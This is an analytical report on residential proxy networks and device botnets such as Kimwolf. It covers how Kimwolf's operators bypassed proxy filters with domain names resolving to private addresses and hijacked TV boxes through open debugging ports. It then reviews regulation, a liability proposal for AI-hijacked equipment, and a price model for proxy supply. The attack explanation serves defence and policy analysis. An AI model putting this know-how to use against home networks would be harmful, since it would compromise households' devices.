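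Hardening probably couldn't remove even a fifth of the supply. Much of the malware that Santos found in IPIDEA's network was Vo1d, which infects cheap Android boxes. Some of these boxes probably carried malware before anyone bought them, and their owners can't count on the manufacturer for a clean update.

Botnets of hacked routers can also be much smaller than those built from devices sold with malware already installed. Lumen has been tracking a botnet of hacked devices called KadNap since August 2025 and counts more than 14,000 of them, mainly Asus routers. XCPE, a botnet of devices whose manufacturer installed the malware, had over 90 times as many. Two botnets are too few to show what share of the market each method supplies, but a manufacturer can clearly enrol a million devices more easily than someone who has to break into them.

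Disclosure rules have a similar gap because malware can install programs from legitimate paid bandwidth-sharing services without the owner's permission. XLab found that a botnet called GreedyRat does this on hijacked television boxes, typically running six to eight such programs on each, according to CyberSec24's *GreedyRat Botnet Hijacks Android TV Boxes for Bandwidth* (2026). The United States accounts for only 4.2% of the botnet's observed requests but supplies the most bandwidth and revenue, so the operators have a good reason to keep looking for American homes.

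### How Kimwolf got behind the router

A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so manufacturers often give the devices behind it little protection of their own. The operators of Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes that XLab counted in December 2025, got past the router through residential proxy services.

A home router won't normally stop a proxy customer from sending requests to other devices in the exit node's home, because the requests arrive through a connection that the exit node opened. Most proxy companies therefore blocked requests to the private addresses that home networks use. The Kimwolf operators got around these blocks with domain names that pointed to private addresses. A filter that didn't check where the name pointed would let the request through, and the exit node then connected to itself or to another device in the house.

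Once inside a home network, attackers often needed no password to control a device. Makers of cheap television boxes had left on a debugging feature meant for the factory, which lets anyone on the same network control the box. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that 67% of the Android devices it analysed in IPIDEA's pool accepted such connections without a password. Kimwolf infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the pool.

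Krebs on Security (2026) describes how this could happen to a careful household. A guest connects a phone to the Wi-Fi, unaware that one of its apps contains proxy software. Attackers rent a connection through the phone, scan the home network and infect a photo frame and a television box, which remain infected after the guest leaves. A separate guest network would normally prevent these infections, because it gives visitors internet access without access to the household's other devices, but the phone itself could still relay traffic.

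Kimwolf grew to about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, and to more than 2 million by the end of the year. By then, Synthient was seeing around 12 million addresses a week, or about six per device.

Kimwolf's operators sold attacks that knocked websites offline, and also proxy connections with unlimited bandwidth for $1,400 a month. Several larger proxy companies mixed Kimwolf's connections into their own pools. The operators also installed Byteconnect, another company's proxy SDK, on hijacked boxes, and Synthient infers that they earned money from the installations.

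The University of Sherbrooke researchers who studied 911 S5 had already warned in 2022 that its customers could reach other resources on an infected computer's network.

### What happened after the fix

On 17 December 2025, Ben Brundage of Synthient notified 11 proxy providers of the weakness. IPIDEA fixed it on 28 December by blocking access to devices on the home network and to many sensitive ports, the numbered channels that programs use to communicate. It told Brundage that the fault was in an old testing module. Spur found that IPIDEA and all its affiliated resellers had allowed unrestricted access to home networks.

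Oxylabs also changed its system and said it had found no sign that Kimwolf had used its network. Brundage told Krebs on Security that many of the bigger providers had taken steps to block the method by July 2026, but that resellers had been far slower.

Several other things happened to Kimwolf at about the time companies closed its main source of new devices, so the effect of that fix is hard to separate from theirs. Kimwolf could otherwise have been a good test of a technical fix, because companies rarely close a botnet's main source of devices on a known date.

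| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From October 2025, over four months | Lumen blocks more than 550 control servers used by Kimwolf and the related Aisuru botnet |
| 28 December | IPIDEA closes the weakness |
| 2 January 2026 | Synthient publishes its findings |
| Late January | Google disrupts IPIDEA |
| Early February | A mistake by Kimwolf's operators costs them more than 600,000 devices |
| 19 March | Authorities seize control systems of Kimwolf and three other botnets |
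| 20 May | Canadian police arrest an alleged operator |

Krebs on Security (2026) wrote in March that Synthient's disclosure had slowed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat", but that several other botnets had since copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for the same vulnerable devices.

The botnet's biggest known loss after the fix was more than 600,000 devices, which its operators lost through what Krebs on Security (2026) called a "rookie mistake". Brundage said the operators had alienated some of their more competent developers. At about the same time, in early February, they overwhelmed I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network, by trying to connect 700,000 infected devices to it as a backup way of controlling them. I2P normally has between 15,000 and 55,000 computers, depending on the estimate.

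The best evidence that the fix worked comes from how quickly Kimwolf used to recover. After an earlier takedown of its control servers, Brundage saw it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, using only IPIDEA's exit nodes. In February he described its numbers as falling significantly, and there seems to be no report of a similar recovery afterwards. That would be expected if IPIDEA had closed the main way in, but Kimwolf's loss of skilled developers could have had the same effect. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of the malware on 3 February, so the operators hadn't given up.

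In March, the U.S. Justice Department and authorities in Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had together compromised more than three million devices, which makes later numbers even harder to interpret. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom American prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 2026). He faces charges in both countries.

A better test would compare daily new infections at IPIDEA before and after 28 December with those at a provider that hadn't yet fixed the weakness. Nobody seems to have published these figures. The fix probably slowed Kimwolf, but we can't say by how much.

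It also left most of the household addresses on the market. IPIDEA's customers could no longer reach a family's photo frame, but they could still relay traffic through the television box they had used to reach it. When Kimwolf infected a second device in that home, it added an exit node behind an address that was already for sale. The guest's phone is an exception, because without the new infections the household's address would have left the pool when the guest left.

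Unit 42 says that turning off the debugging feature, or limiting it to a USB cable, removes Kimwolf's main way of spreading. Manufacturers could have done this before shipping the boxes, which would have protected the owners and the websites Kimwolf attacked. But any box that came with IPIDEA's software would still have been an IPIDEA exit node.

### Security laws in Britain and the EU

Britain's product security rules have applied to most connected consumer devices since April 2024. They ban universal default passwords, and they require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long a device will get updates, though they set no minimum period. The password ban should make new routers harder to take over by guessing. It is less clear whether the ban covers the debugging feature Kimwolf used to get in, because that feature required no password.

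The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, new products will need secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers will generally have to provide security updates for at least five years. A box with an open debugging feature would probably violate these rules. Devices that reach the EU market before that date are mostly exempt from the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. The exemption applies to individual devices, so new units of an older model will have to comply.

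A rule about secure settings is unlikely to deter a manufacturer that installs malware on purpose. The Act could still help because importers and shops have duties too, and authorities can order them to stop selling a product. These sellers are usually easier to find than a factory abroad that makes boxes under other companies' names. But neither law bans a proxy SDK that the user has agreed to.

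### American restrictions on foreign-made routers

The United States has focused on where routers come from. On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-produced consumer routers to its list of equipment it considers a national security risk, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026). New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale. Models already approved can stay on the market, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains, so the rule does nothing about vulnerable routers already in people's homes.

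The FCC generally prohibits changes to foreign-made routers it has already approved, and its exception for critical software updates was due to end in 2027. In May it extended the exception to 2029 after meetings with industry representatives, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026). Households often keep a router for many years, so ending updates could give attackers more devices to enrol.

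Manufacturers can also apply for exemptions, but they must disclose their supply chains and ownership. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ASUS can introduce new foreign-made models until 6 March 2028, while TP-Link had no exemption as of September. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports two more approvals.

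This information might expose a company like Videostrong, which built malware into its own products. It is less useful against KadNap, whose operators mainly hijack routers from ASUS, one of the exempted companies. A router can have a well-documented supply chain and still contain a flaw that its owner never patches. The router rule also does not cover television boxes, which supplied many more of the known exit nodes.

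### LG's ban and the limits of Google's scanner

App-store owners can remove proxy software that people have agreed to install. In July 2026, LG said it would suspend apps that turn its televisions into residential proxies unless the developers removed that option (Krebs on Security, 2026). LG senior vice president John Taylor said that a proxy network was "not an intended use" for the televisions and that the company would check new apps more closely.

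LG's rule applies even if the owner knows exactly what the app does, so enforcing it doesn't require deciding what counts as informed consent. Bright Data replied that it follows LG's and Samsung's terms, that every user opts in, and that PwC has now audited its practices twice. Some owners may lose an option they wanted. Bright Data's Pac-Man app, for instance, let people share their connection instead of watching advertisements. One reader of Krebs on Security asked why LG should limit what he could do with a device he had paid for.

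It isn't clear how many exit nodes the ban will remove. LG said in July that its review was "well underway", but there seems to be no later count of the apps, and Spur never measured how many televisions were relaying traffic. LG's ban also doesn't apply to Samsung's televisions.

Google's protection for Android has a larger gap, because its Play Protect scanner works only on certified devices and the television boxes in the Popa botnet run unofficial versions of Android. Google can therefore clean up an ordinary phone much more easily than the cheap boxes that proxy operators have relied on. During the action against IPIDEA, Google identified more than 600 apps that contained the network's SDKs, according to Help Net Security. On certified devices, Play Protect removed those apps and blocked new installations, and Google used it against NetNut's SDKs in July.

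Certification is still a useful guide for buyers, though XCPE also reached some certified models. According to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes*, neither a box's model number nor its certification status can confirm that it is infected.

IST sees app stores and retailers as the main places to reduce the supply, and asks whether the EU's Digital Markets Act will help or hinder them. That law requires the largest phone platforms to allow other app stores. If an SDK maker can move to a store with weaker rules, a ban in one store will remove fewer exit nodes.

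### Should owners pay when an AI hijacks their equipment?

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested using liability to get equipment secured. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, January 2025) develops a strategy he calls d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving one government or company control over them.

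According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin's proposals for AI safety include liability, mainly for users, deployers and developers, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware. In a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*, he extends liability to the owners or operators of "any equipment that an AI takes over" while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action.

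The proposal would let victims claim compensation even if nobody found out who was running the AI, which is a real possibility when its traffic goes through other people's homes. It would also give a company that rents out thousands of servers a strong reason to secure them. Such a company has security staff and logs, and it can buy insurance.

Householders have none of these advantages. Krebs on Security points out that most people can't easily tell whether a device at home is infected or vulnerable, and that consumers lack the tools to find out. Whittaker reports that even internet providers and the US government have trouble seeing these networks clearly. In the example with the guest, a court would hold a family responsible for an app on someone else's phone.

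The threat of liability would also give each household very little reason to act. Suppose a disaster caused $1 billion in damage through 2 million hijacked devices, and a court divided the bill equally. Each owner would owe $500. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand each year, each owner's expected cost would be 50 cents a year, so replacing the television box with a $40 one would take 80 years to pay off. If victims could instead claim the whole amount from any one owner, they would bankrupt that owner and still recover almost none of the money.

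The rule may not apply to most residential proxies. The proxy operator or its supplier, not the AI agent that rents the connection, took over the television box earlier, perhaps years before the agent existed.

Who would be liable depends largely on what "operators" means. Videostrong could install apps and enter keystrokes on its boxes remotely, and a proxy company decides which requests each exit node carries, so both could reasonably count as operators of the equipment. If the law made them liable instead of householders, liability would fall on the companies that can see the problem and act on it. IPIDEA closed the Kimwolf weakness for its whole network 11 days after Brundage's email, while owners would have had to find and change a setting on millions of separate boxes.

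App stores can inspect apps before approving them, as Spur showed by searching thousands of television apps from the outside. Strict liability could lead stores to ban every proxy app, including those that people knowingly choose. Foreign manufacturers may ignore a court judgment, so a workable law would probably need to cover importers and retailers as well.

Owners could still have a smaller duty to act once someone tells them about a specific problem. Gold (2026), in *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat*, argues that large American internet providers should detect suspicious activity and warn the customer. He also thinks firms that sell lists of abused addresses have little incentive to report those addresses, because their data would lose value if the problem shrank. A provider's warning would normally identify the household but not the device, so the customer would also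 need practical help.

### Identity checks on proxy customers

Governments could also require proxy companies to verify their customers. Unlike hardening, this would work the same way whether an exit node was a hacked router, a box infected in the factory or a television whose owner had agreed to share the connection. Investigators who reached the gateway could then ask for the customer's name. Bright Data and the other companies in Spur's study say they already check who their customers are and what they want the connections for.

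The companies that cause the most trouble are the least likely to comply with a rule requiring them to verify customers. A seller that knowingly offers hijacked connections gains customers by not asking questions, and it can operate from a country that doesn't enforce the rule. A careful network may verify a reseller but never learn who the reseller's customers are. Criminals can also use stolen documents or pay someone else to open an account.

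Lawful customers have reasons to object. A retailer that compares prices may not want a supplier to keep a record of its research, and a small developer may find the paperwork too expensive. A journalist or dissident could be in danger if a government obtained the records or someone stole them. People without accepted identity documents might lose access. Websites often block Tor and commercial VPNs, and a reader of Krebs on Security wrote, with exaggeration, that residential proxies were the only way to use many websites anonymously.

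The objections are strongest when an operator connects a customer's identity to every site they visit. A law could require proof of identity without requiring companies to keep browsing records. This would protect lawful users better but make it harder for investigators to connect a customer to a particular crime.

Another compromise, exempting small purchases, would still leave room for fraud. At 20 megabytes per sign-up, a 5-gigabyte exemption would be enough to create 250 accounts, and a fraudster could split a large order among several buyers. A limit low enough to stop this would also deny the exemption to many ordinary customers.

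Checks on suppliers would raise fewer privacy concerns. When Byteconnect's software registers a device, it sends an identifier for the publisher, presumably the business or person who distributed the software. A proxy company could verify each publisher before paying for installations, and investigate any publisher whose devices were nearly all cheap television boxes. IPIDEA told Krebs on Security that it had a three-level review of its suppliers when its pool contained millions of vulnerable addresses. A regulator would therefore need to test such checks, not just ask whether they exist.

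## How much would hardening raise costs, and what would buyers use instead?

Better-secured routers would probably add only a few per cent to the cost of opening an account, even for customers who always connect through other people's homes. A much larger drop in the supply of home connections could in theory more than double that cost, but many customers would switch to another kind of connection before home IP addresses became that expensive.

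### From lost supply to a higher price

Suppose hardening removes a fraction f of the household connections for sale. The remaining connections become more expensive, which gives sellers a reason to enrol new devices and leads some customers to buy less. Both reactions limit the price rise.

Economists describe these reactions with elasticities. If the elasticity of supply, a, is 1, sellers offer about 1% more connections when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity of demand, b, is 0.5, customers buy about 0.5% fewer. The simplest model assumes that a and b are the same at every price.

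Set the old price and the old amount of traffic sold to 1, and call the new price k. After hardening, sellers offer (1 − f) × k^a and customers want k^(−b). The price settles where the two amounts are equal:

(1 − f) × k^a = k^(−b)

Collecting the powers of k on one side gives k^(a + b) = 1/(1 − f), and therefore:

k = (1 − f)^(−1/(a + b))

If a is 1, b is 0.5 and hardening removes 30% of the supply, k is 1.27. Sellers then offer 0.7 × 1.27 = 0.89 of the old amount, which matches the 1.27^(−0.5) = 0.89 that customers want. The market shrinks by only 11% because the higher price attracts new devices.

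The values of f, a and b in the next table are illustrative.

| Supply removed (f) | Price multiple if a + b = 1.5 | Price multiple if a + b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 1.27 | 2.04 |
| 80% | 2.92 | 25 |

A sum of 0.5 describes a market where sellers struggle to find new devices and customers have little choice but to pay, which is most plausible in the first weeks after a sudden loss of supply. Hardening is slow because households keep routers for years, so sellers and customers would have time to adjust, and 1.5 is more realistic. The 25-fold increase would happen only if most of the supply vanished at once and nothing replaced it.

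### From the price to the total bill

A customer's total cost rises by s(k − 1), where s is the network connection's share of that total. The next table uses 5% for the customer who rents one server, 11% for each of 10,000 free accounts, and 80% for the same accounts if the customer keeps using them for three months.

| Change in network price | Added cost if s = 5% | If s = 11% | If s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
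| 27% higher | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 2.04 times | 5% | 11% | 83% |
| 2.92 times | 10% | 21% | 154% |
| 25 times | 120% | 264% | 1,920% |

The customer with one server was spending only a dollar on the network, and the 120% increase comes to about $24 over the six months. That percentage excludes the server's rent. If the rent is $120 over the six months, the $24 adds 17% to the bill. If the customer rents a powerful AI chip at $2 an hour, it adds about 0.3%.

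The calculation holds traffic constant, so it overstates the increase for customers who can use less at the new price. It also leaves out any rise in other costs. If the remaining addresses work less well, customers waste phone numbers and labour too, and the true increase is larger.

### How well do we know the inputs?

Some evidence for f comes from Layer3 Intel, which sees more than 70 million residential proxy addresses live at any given time. The 1.06 million that the NetNut takedown removed would be about 1.5% of them. By the formula, a loss that small raises prices by 1% to 3%, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary changes in discounts. We can therefore infer very little about the effect of a larger loss from the lack of a visible price jump after NetNut.

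The action against XCPE may be more informative. Experts cited by Krebs on Security expect it to cut off more than 10 million devices in addition to the 1.3 million boxes. If each had been a separate exit node with its own address, f would be about 16% and prices should rise by 12% to 42%. These estimates are generous, because many of the devices may share an address with another exit node or join another botnet. But even a rough price survey would probably detect an increase of 42%.

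Stopping break-ins could probably remove less than 20% of the supply. Removing the full 20% (f = 20%) would raise the price by 16% to 56%, which would add 1% to 3% to the cost of the server account and 2% to 6% to the cost of each free account. Removing 80% would also require action against infected television boxes and proxy SDKs.

The supply elasticity, a, is harder to estimate. Proxyway says that prices fell by up to 75% between 2023 and 2025, so sellers had to move two to three times as much traffic to earn the same revenue. Supply grew while prices were falling, so something other than price must have brought in the new devices, probably including botnets. The quick recovery of individual networks can also mislead. Google observed that damaged operators buy capacity from competitors, which moves connections between brands without adding any. A better measure would be how many new devices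 SDK makers and sharing apps enrol when they raise their payments.

The useful evidence for b is probably in sellers' own accounts. One company in Proxyway's survey doubled its price for 50 GB within a year by withdrawing a long-running discount. Its sales before and after would show how its customers reacted, but some could have switched to a competitor, which they couldn't do to avoid the increase if every seller's price doubled. NetNut's revenue from proxies fell in 2025 even though its customers used far more traffic. A price cut lowers revenue when b is below 1, and growing demand from AI companies should have raised revenue, so the fall points to a low b. But six customers supplied half of NetNut's revenue, so a few large discounts could also explain it.

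The share s is the best documented of the four quantities for customers who need only a phone number and a connection, because the Cambridge index covers verification prices. For accounts that need a payment method or an identity document, estimates of s are mostly guesswork.

### What could replace a hijacked home?

A customer who can't get a hijacked home connection has several alternatives. This table shows Proxyway's median prices per gigabyte for 50 GB and the failure rates from its tests on popular websites.

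| Alternative | Cost | Capacity | How often services reject it | Who could trace the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial VPN | Usually a few dollars a month | Ample bandwidth, but many customers per address | Often, though no good published rate | The VPN company, through account and payment records |
| Tor | Free | About 1,600 exit relays | Very often, though no good published rate | Nobody on the route alone |
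| Data-centre proxy | $0.54 per GB | Median advertised pool of 150,000 addresses | 43% of test requests failed | The seller |
| Mobile proxy | $3.50 per GB | More than a million addresses in the largest pool tested | 25% failed | The seller, while the carrier can locate the SIM card |
| Block registered to look residential | About $5 a month per address (assumed) | Tens of thousands of addresses per operator | Seldom at first, and then a whole block at once | The seller, the block's holder and the carrier that announces it |
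| Consenting household | $3.00 per GB | Millions of addresses | 26% failed | The proxy company, if it checks its customers |

The failure rates are not directly comparable, because Proxyway tested household and mobile addresses on Amazon, Google and Instagram, but data-centre addresses only on Amazon and Google. Its software also had trouble with Google whatever the address, so not every failure was a rejection. The tests involved loading pages, which is easier than opening an account. The household prices cover everything that established companies sell, which may include access through devices whose owners did not agree to it.

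**VPNs and Tor** are the cheapest alternatives and the easiest to recognise. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* examined two anonymising proxy services in countries where they seemed popular and found that most of their addresses had very large numbers of users. Blocking such an address turns away many people at once, but websites may accept this because those users can usually switch the service off.

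China has a developed market of sellers, known as airports, that carry customers' traffic past the national firewall. According to *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026), many charge more for exits that give access to services in high demand. Customers can pay with Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can normally identify their users, so the payment may be easy to trace to a customer even when the exit address hides them from websites.

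Tor sends traffic through several volunteers' machines, and no single machine has both the user's address and the destination, so it is the hardest of these options to trace through the network. But its exits are few and public, so a website can block all of Tor with one short list. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) counts 1,597 exits in 222 networks and estimates that one of those networks handles about 22% of exit traffic.

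Most data-centre addresses are easy to identify, but some still work well. The best pool succeeded in 80% of Proxyway's tests, compared with 74% for the median household pool. Anyone who only wants to read pages on a website that does little blocking may have little reason to pay for a home address.

Mobile proxies used to cost two or three times as much as household ones, but one seller has cut its rates by up to 98%, and some pools are now cheaper than their household equivalents. Websites are also reluctant to block mobile addresses. The supply is smaller, though. In the United States, the largest pool Proxyway tested returned about 152,000 distinct mobile addresses, compared with 961,000 household addresses in a test with about four times as many requests.

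Many mobile proxies are ordinary people's phones with an SDK installed, so stricter app stores would reduce this supply as well, but they wouldn't affect SIM farms. Nearly 60% of the 56 new proxy companies that Proxyway found sell mobile connections, often from equipment they built themselves, which suggests that this supply can grow quickly. Police can also seize SIM farm equipment, as the operation in Latvia showed.

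**Blocks registered to look residential.** A broker can buy or lease a range of addresses and pay a consumer internet provider to announce it, so other networks send traffic for those addresses through that provider. Databases that classify addresses by the provider's name then label them residential, although no household uses them. CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a bot that used about 51,600 American addresses. Most were scattered, as real home addresses are, but 141 blocks each contained more than 100, and brokers and proxy companies held the busiest blocks.

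An operator can assemble a large pool this way. CrowdSec's *The PaperPhone Cluster* (2026) found 75,000 addresses in 230 blocks, apparently spread over 43 countries and all seemingly used by one operator within two weeks. Such a pool is easy to block, though, because a list of those 230 blocks would cover every address.

Hardening wouldn't affect these blocks, but the police and internet providers can disrupt them. *The FBI & Google Disrupt NetNut's Residential Proxy Network* (Dubois, 2026) reports that when the FBI seized NetNut's domains, it also seized the domain of DiviNetworks, which supplied NetNut with addresses under contracts with internet providers. Proxyway also found more than 900,000 American addresses in one company's pool that belonged to little-known networks registered to Comcast. It suspected that someone had announced them without permission, but had no proof. Comcast had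 already deactivated some of those networks by the time Proxyway processed its data.

Households that agree to share their connections could replace a large part of the lost supply. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* collected its 2.1 million IP addresses from two services that pay people to share bandwidth, and only about 12% of those addresses had appeared in earlier research collections. Layer3 Intel observed 38.5 million addresses in Bright Data's pool over roughly a month. Of those, 15.7 million appeared on no other network it tracks, except possibly NetNut. These figures count addresses, not homes, and an address's presence on only one network doesn't prove that its owner agreed to share it.

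Proxy companies are less useful to criminals when the device owners have agreed to share their connections. Nearly all the companies in Proxyway's survey block or limit access to sensitive sites, usually including banks and government services. Customer checks are weaker, with nine of the 13 companies asking for identification only after something looks suspicious or when a customer wants fewer restrictions. Companies may also not follow their stated policies. Proxyway lists NetNut among the four with routine checks, but Dubois reports that people could buy NetNut proxies without giving a real name.

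Free proxies are a poor replacement. In *Free Proxies Unmasked*, Mehanna, Rudametkin and colleagues (2024) collected 640,693 of them from public lists over 30 months and found that only 34.5% ever worked. Nearly 17,000 altered the pages they relayed. About 42,000 seemed to run on one manufacturer's routers. Many of those routers were probably hijacked, so hardening would reduce this supply too.

### How an alternative caps the price

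At 25 times today's median of $3.00, household traffic would cost $75 per gigabyte. Few people would pay that while mobile traffic costs $3.50 and fails about as often. Sellers of household connections could raise prices by only about 17% before losing buyers who are equally happy with a mobile connection, as long as mobile sellers can serve everyone who switches.

If the nearest usable alternative costs four times as much as a household connection does today, k can't go much above 4. The customer with a 5% network share then pays at most 15% more, instead of 120%.

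A cheap alternative that often fails can still cap the price of household addresses, but the level of the cap depends on what each failure costs. For example, a sign-up attempt might use 20 megabytes of traffic and 31 cents' worth of phone verification and labour. If sign-ups succeed as often as Proxyway's page requests did, each working account costs about 50 cents with a household address at $3.00 per gigabyte and 56 cents with a data-centre address. The data-centre address becomes the better buy, despite failing more often, once the household price rises above about $5.28 per gigabyte, or 1.8 times the current price.

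If each failed attempt also wastes a $5 identity document, the cap on the residential proxy price rises to about $79 per gigabyte, or 26 times the current price, because customers would pay up to that much to avoid wasting more documents. If a website rejects every data-centre address, the option of using one doesn't cap the price of reaching that site.

The constant-elasticity formula does not account for this. It assumes that customers are as sensitive to price changes at $75 as at $3, even though more alternatives become attractive as the price rises. The formula is reasonable for modest losses of supply but probably exaggerates the effect of very large ones, at least where websites accept something other than a residential IP address.

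### Can scarcity hurt while prices stay low?

Even when the average price is low, a customer may not be able to get the right address at the right time. Wes (2026) makes this argument in *NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown*, written for the security site AlphaHunt. Attackers need addresses that look clean, come from the right place, change when required and stay online, so he judges a takedown by how much usable capacity it removes.

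A lower success rate can raise total cost substantially because it increases all spending per working account, while a higher network price increases only the network's share of the bill. If the success rate falls from 75% to 60%, each working account costs 25% more. For a customer whose network access makes up 5% of the bill, the network price would have to rise to six times its original level to add as much.

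A shortage would probably appear first in particular locations, because the supply doesn't match the places that fraudsters want to imitate. On the Windows computers that Corrons and Rubín examined, India had about 294,000 active users of proxy software and Vietnam 177,000, while the United States came tenth with 56,000, or roughly 2% of the total. One seller already doubles its price for advanced location filters, and another charges up to 15 times its lowest price for a combination of location and other options. American addresses are also slightly more likely to be known proxies. IPinfo's database recognised 49% of them in the median company's pool, compared with 45% worldwide.

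The number of available addresses matters most to people who need many in one place. If a city has 1,000 exit nodes and a fraudster wants to submit 10,000 applications there within a day, each address has to carry ten. If hardening removes 80% of the nodes, each remaining address has to carry 50, which is much easier for a bank to notice, even if the price per gigabyte hasn't changed.

Current measurements show no general shortage of this kind. Most networks kept their addresses online for a surprisingly long time in 30-minute tests. In Proxyway's test, one company supplied 961,000 different American addresses over 14 days and 1.2 million requests. Removing 80% of those would leave about 192,000, which is plenty for one customer but perhaps not for thousands who all want addresses in the same cities.

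The argument is therefore strong for mass fraud aimed at a particular area but weak for someone who needs only one account and can try again the next day.

### Who would pay more?

The fraudster with 10,000 free accounts spends $400 of a $3,500 budget on the network. A 27% increase would add $107, and a near-tripling would add about $770. The effect depends on the earnings per account. A spammer who makes a few cents from each one may have to stop, while someone who files false benefit claims worth thousands of dollars won't notice. A shortage of addresses near the victims would hurt that second fraudster more.

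Customers of the cheapest sellers could face a much steeper price rise than average. Botnet operators often charge less than 50 cents per gigabyte. If they lost their devices and their customers had to pay the $3.00 median, those customers would pay at least six times as much, even if established companies barely changed their prices. But two established companies charge $1.00 or less for their basic products, so customers who accepted the restrictions on those products might pay only two or three times as much.

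A patient state group may build a relay network from hijacked routers instead of buying connections. Hardening would reach its devices more directly than those other customers use, but the group needs very few. Suppose a million routers are vulnerable and hardening secures 80%. A network the size of LapDogs, with about 1,000 devices, would need 0.5% of the remaining 200,000. If the group replaced every device monthly, it would use 12,000 a year, or 6%. Its operators would spend more time searching and might have to reuse devices that defenders already know, but they could keep operating.

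An AI agent that needs one account would pay very little more. If cheap labour cut the cost of its server account to $6.76, including $1 for the network, a near-tripling of the network price would add $1.92. That is 28% of the account's cost but almost nothing compared with the price of running a capable model. The agent might not need a household address to rent the server. The increase would matter more to an agent that earned money by opening accounts in bulk, because its costs would be like the fraudster's, but with less spent on labour and a larger share on the network.

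Lawful customers who move a lot of data would probably pay the largest sums. NetNut's six biggest customers spent an average of about $3.3 million each in 2025. If they spent all of that on proxies, a 27% price increase would cost each about $900,000 more a year. Companies like these would look for savings first, for example by collecting fewer pages or using data-centre addresses where they can. Fraudsters with high profits would keep buying, so scarcity could shrink the market and raise the criminal share of its traffic.

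Operators who kept their devices could benefit. In the example where 30% of the supply disappears, the price rises by 27% and sales fall by 11%, so total revenue grows by about 13%. Each remaining hijacked router brings in more revenue than before, which gives operators more reason to hijack others. Unless hardening outpaces these new hijackings, some of the lost supply will return.

### What would change the answer?

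Websites could make household addresses less valuable by trusting them less. According to Layer3 Intel, Google Search has started to do this by showing puzzles to visitors from known residential proxy addresses if their browsers have no cookies or history, but not to visitors from other household addresses. SerpApi, a company that collects Google results in bulk, normally took about two seconds per request, but in June and July 2026 its hourly average repeatedly jumped to between 10 and 30 seconds. Its requests still succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the main effect was delay. Layer3 Intel attributes the delays to the puzzles, though it can't rule out other causes.

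Other websites look at the browser instead of the address. The bot in CrowdSec's American case changed addresses constantly, but 63% of them presented the same browser and device details, which a new home address didn't hide. CrowdSec could count only the bots its test caught, so that figure doesn't show how many better-disguised ones got through.

If most websites worked this way, a household address would succeed only slightly more often than a data-centre one, and customers would stop paying extra for it. Hardening would have little effect on anyone's costs, because the devices it protects would no longer supply anything scarce. But if AI agents learned to imitate ordinary browsers and human behaviour perfectly, websites might rely more on addresses again, and losing home connections would hurt customers more.

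Changes to the alternatives also affect the price. Corrons and Rubín note that Samsung followed LG in acting against proxy software in television apps. This raises f without securing any routers. If internet providers also refused to announce brokers' address blocks, and mobile carriers shut down SIM farms, customers would have fewer alternatives and the caps on the price would rise. Stricter identity checks would also raise the caps, as in the example with the $5 document, although network access would then be a smaller share of each account's cost.
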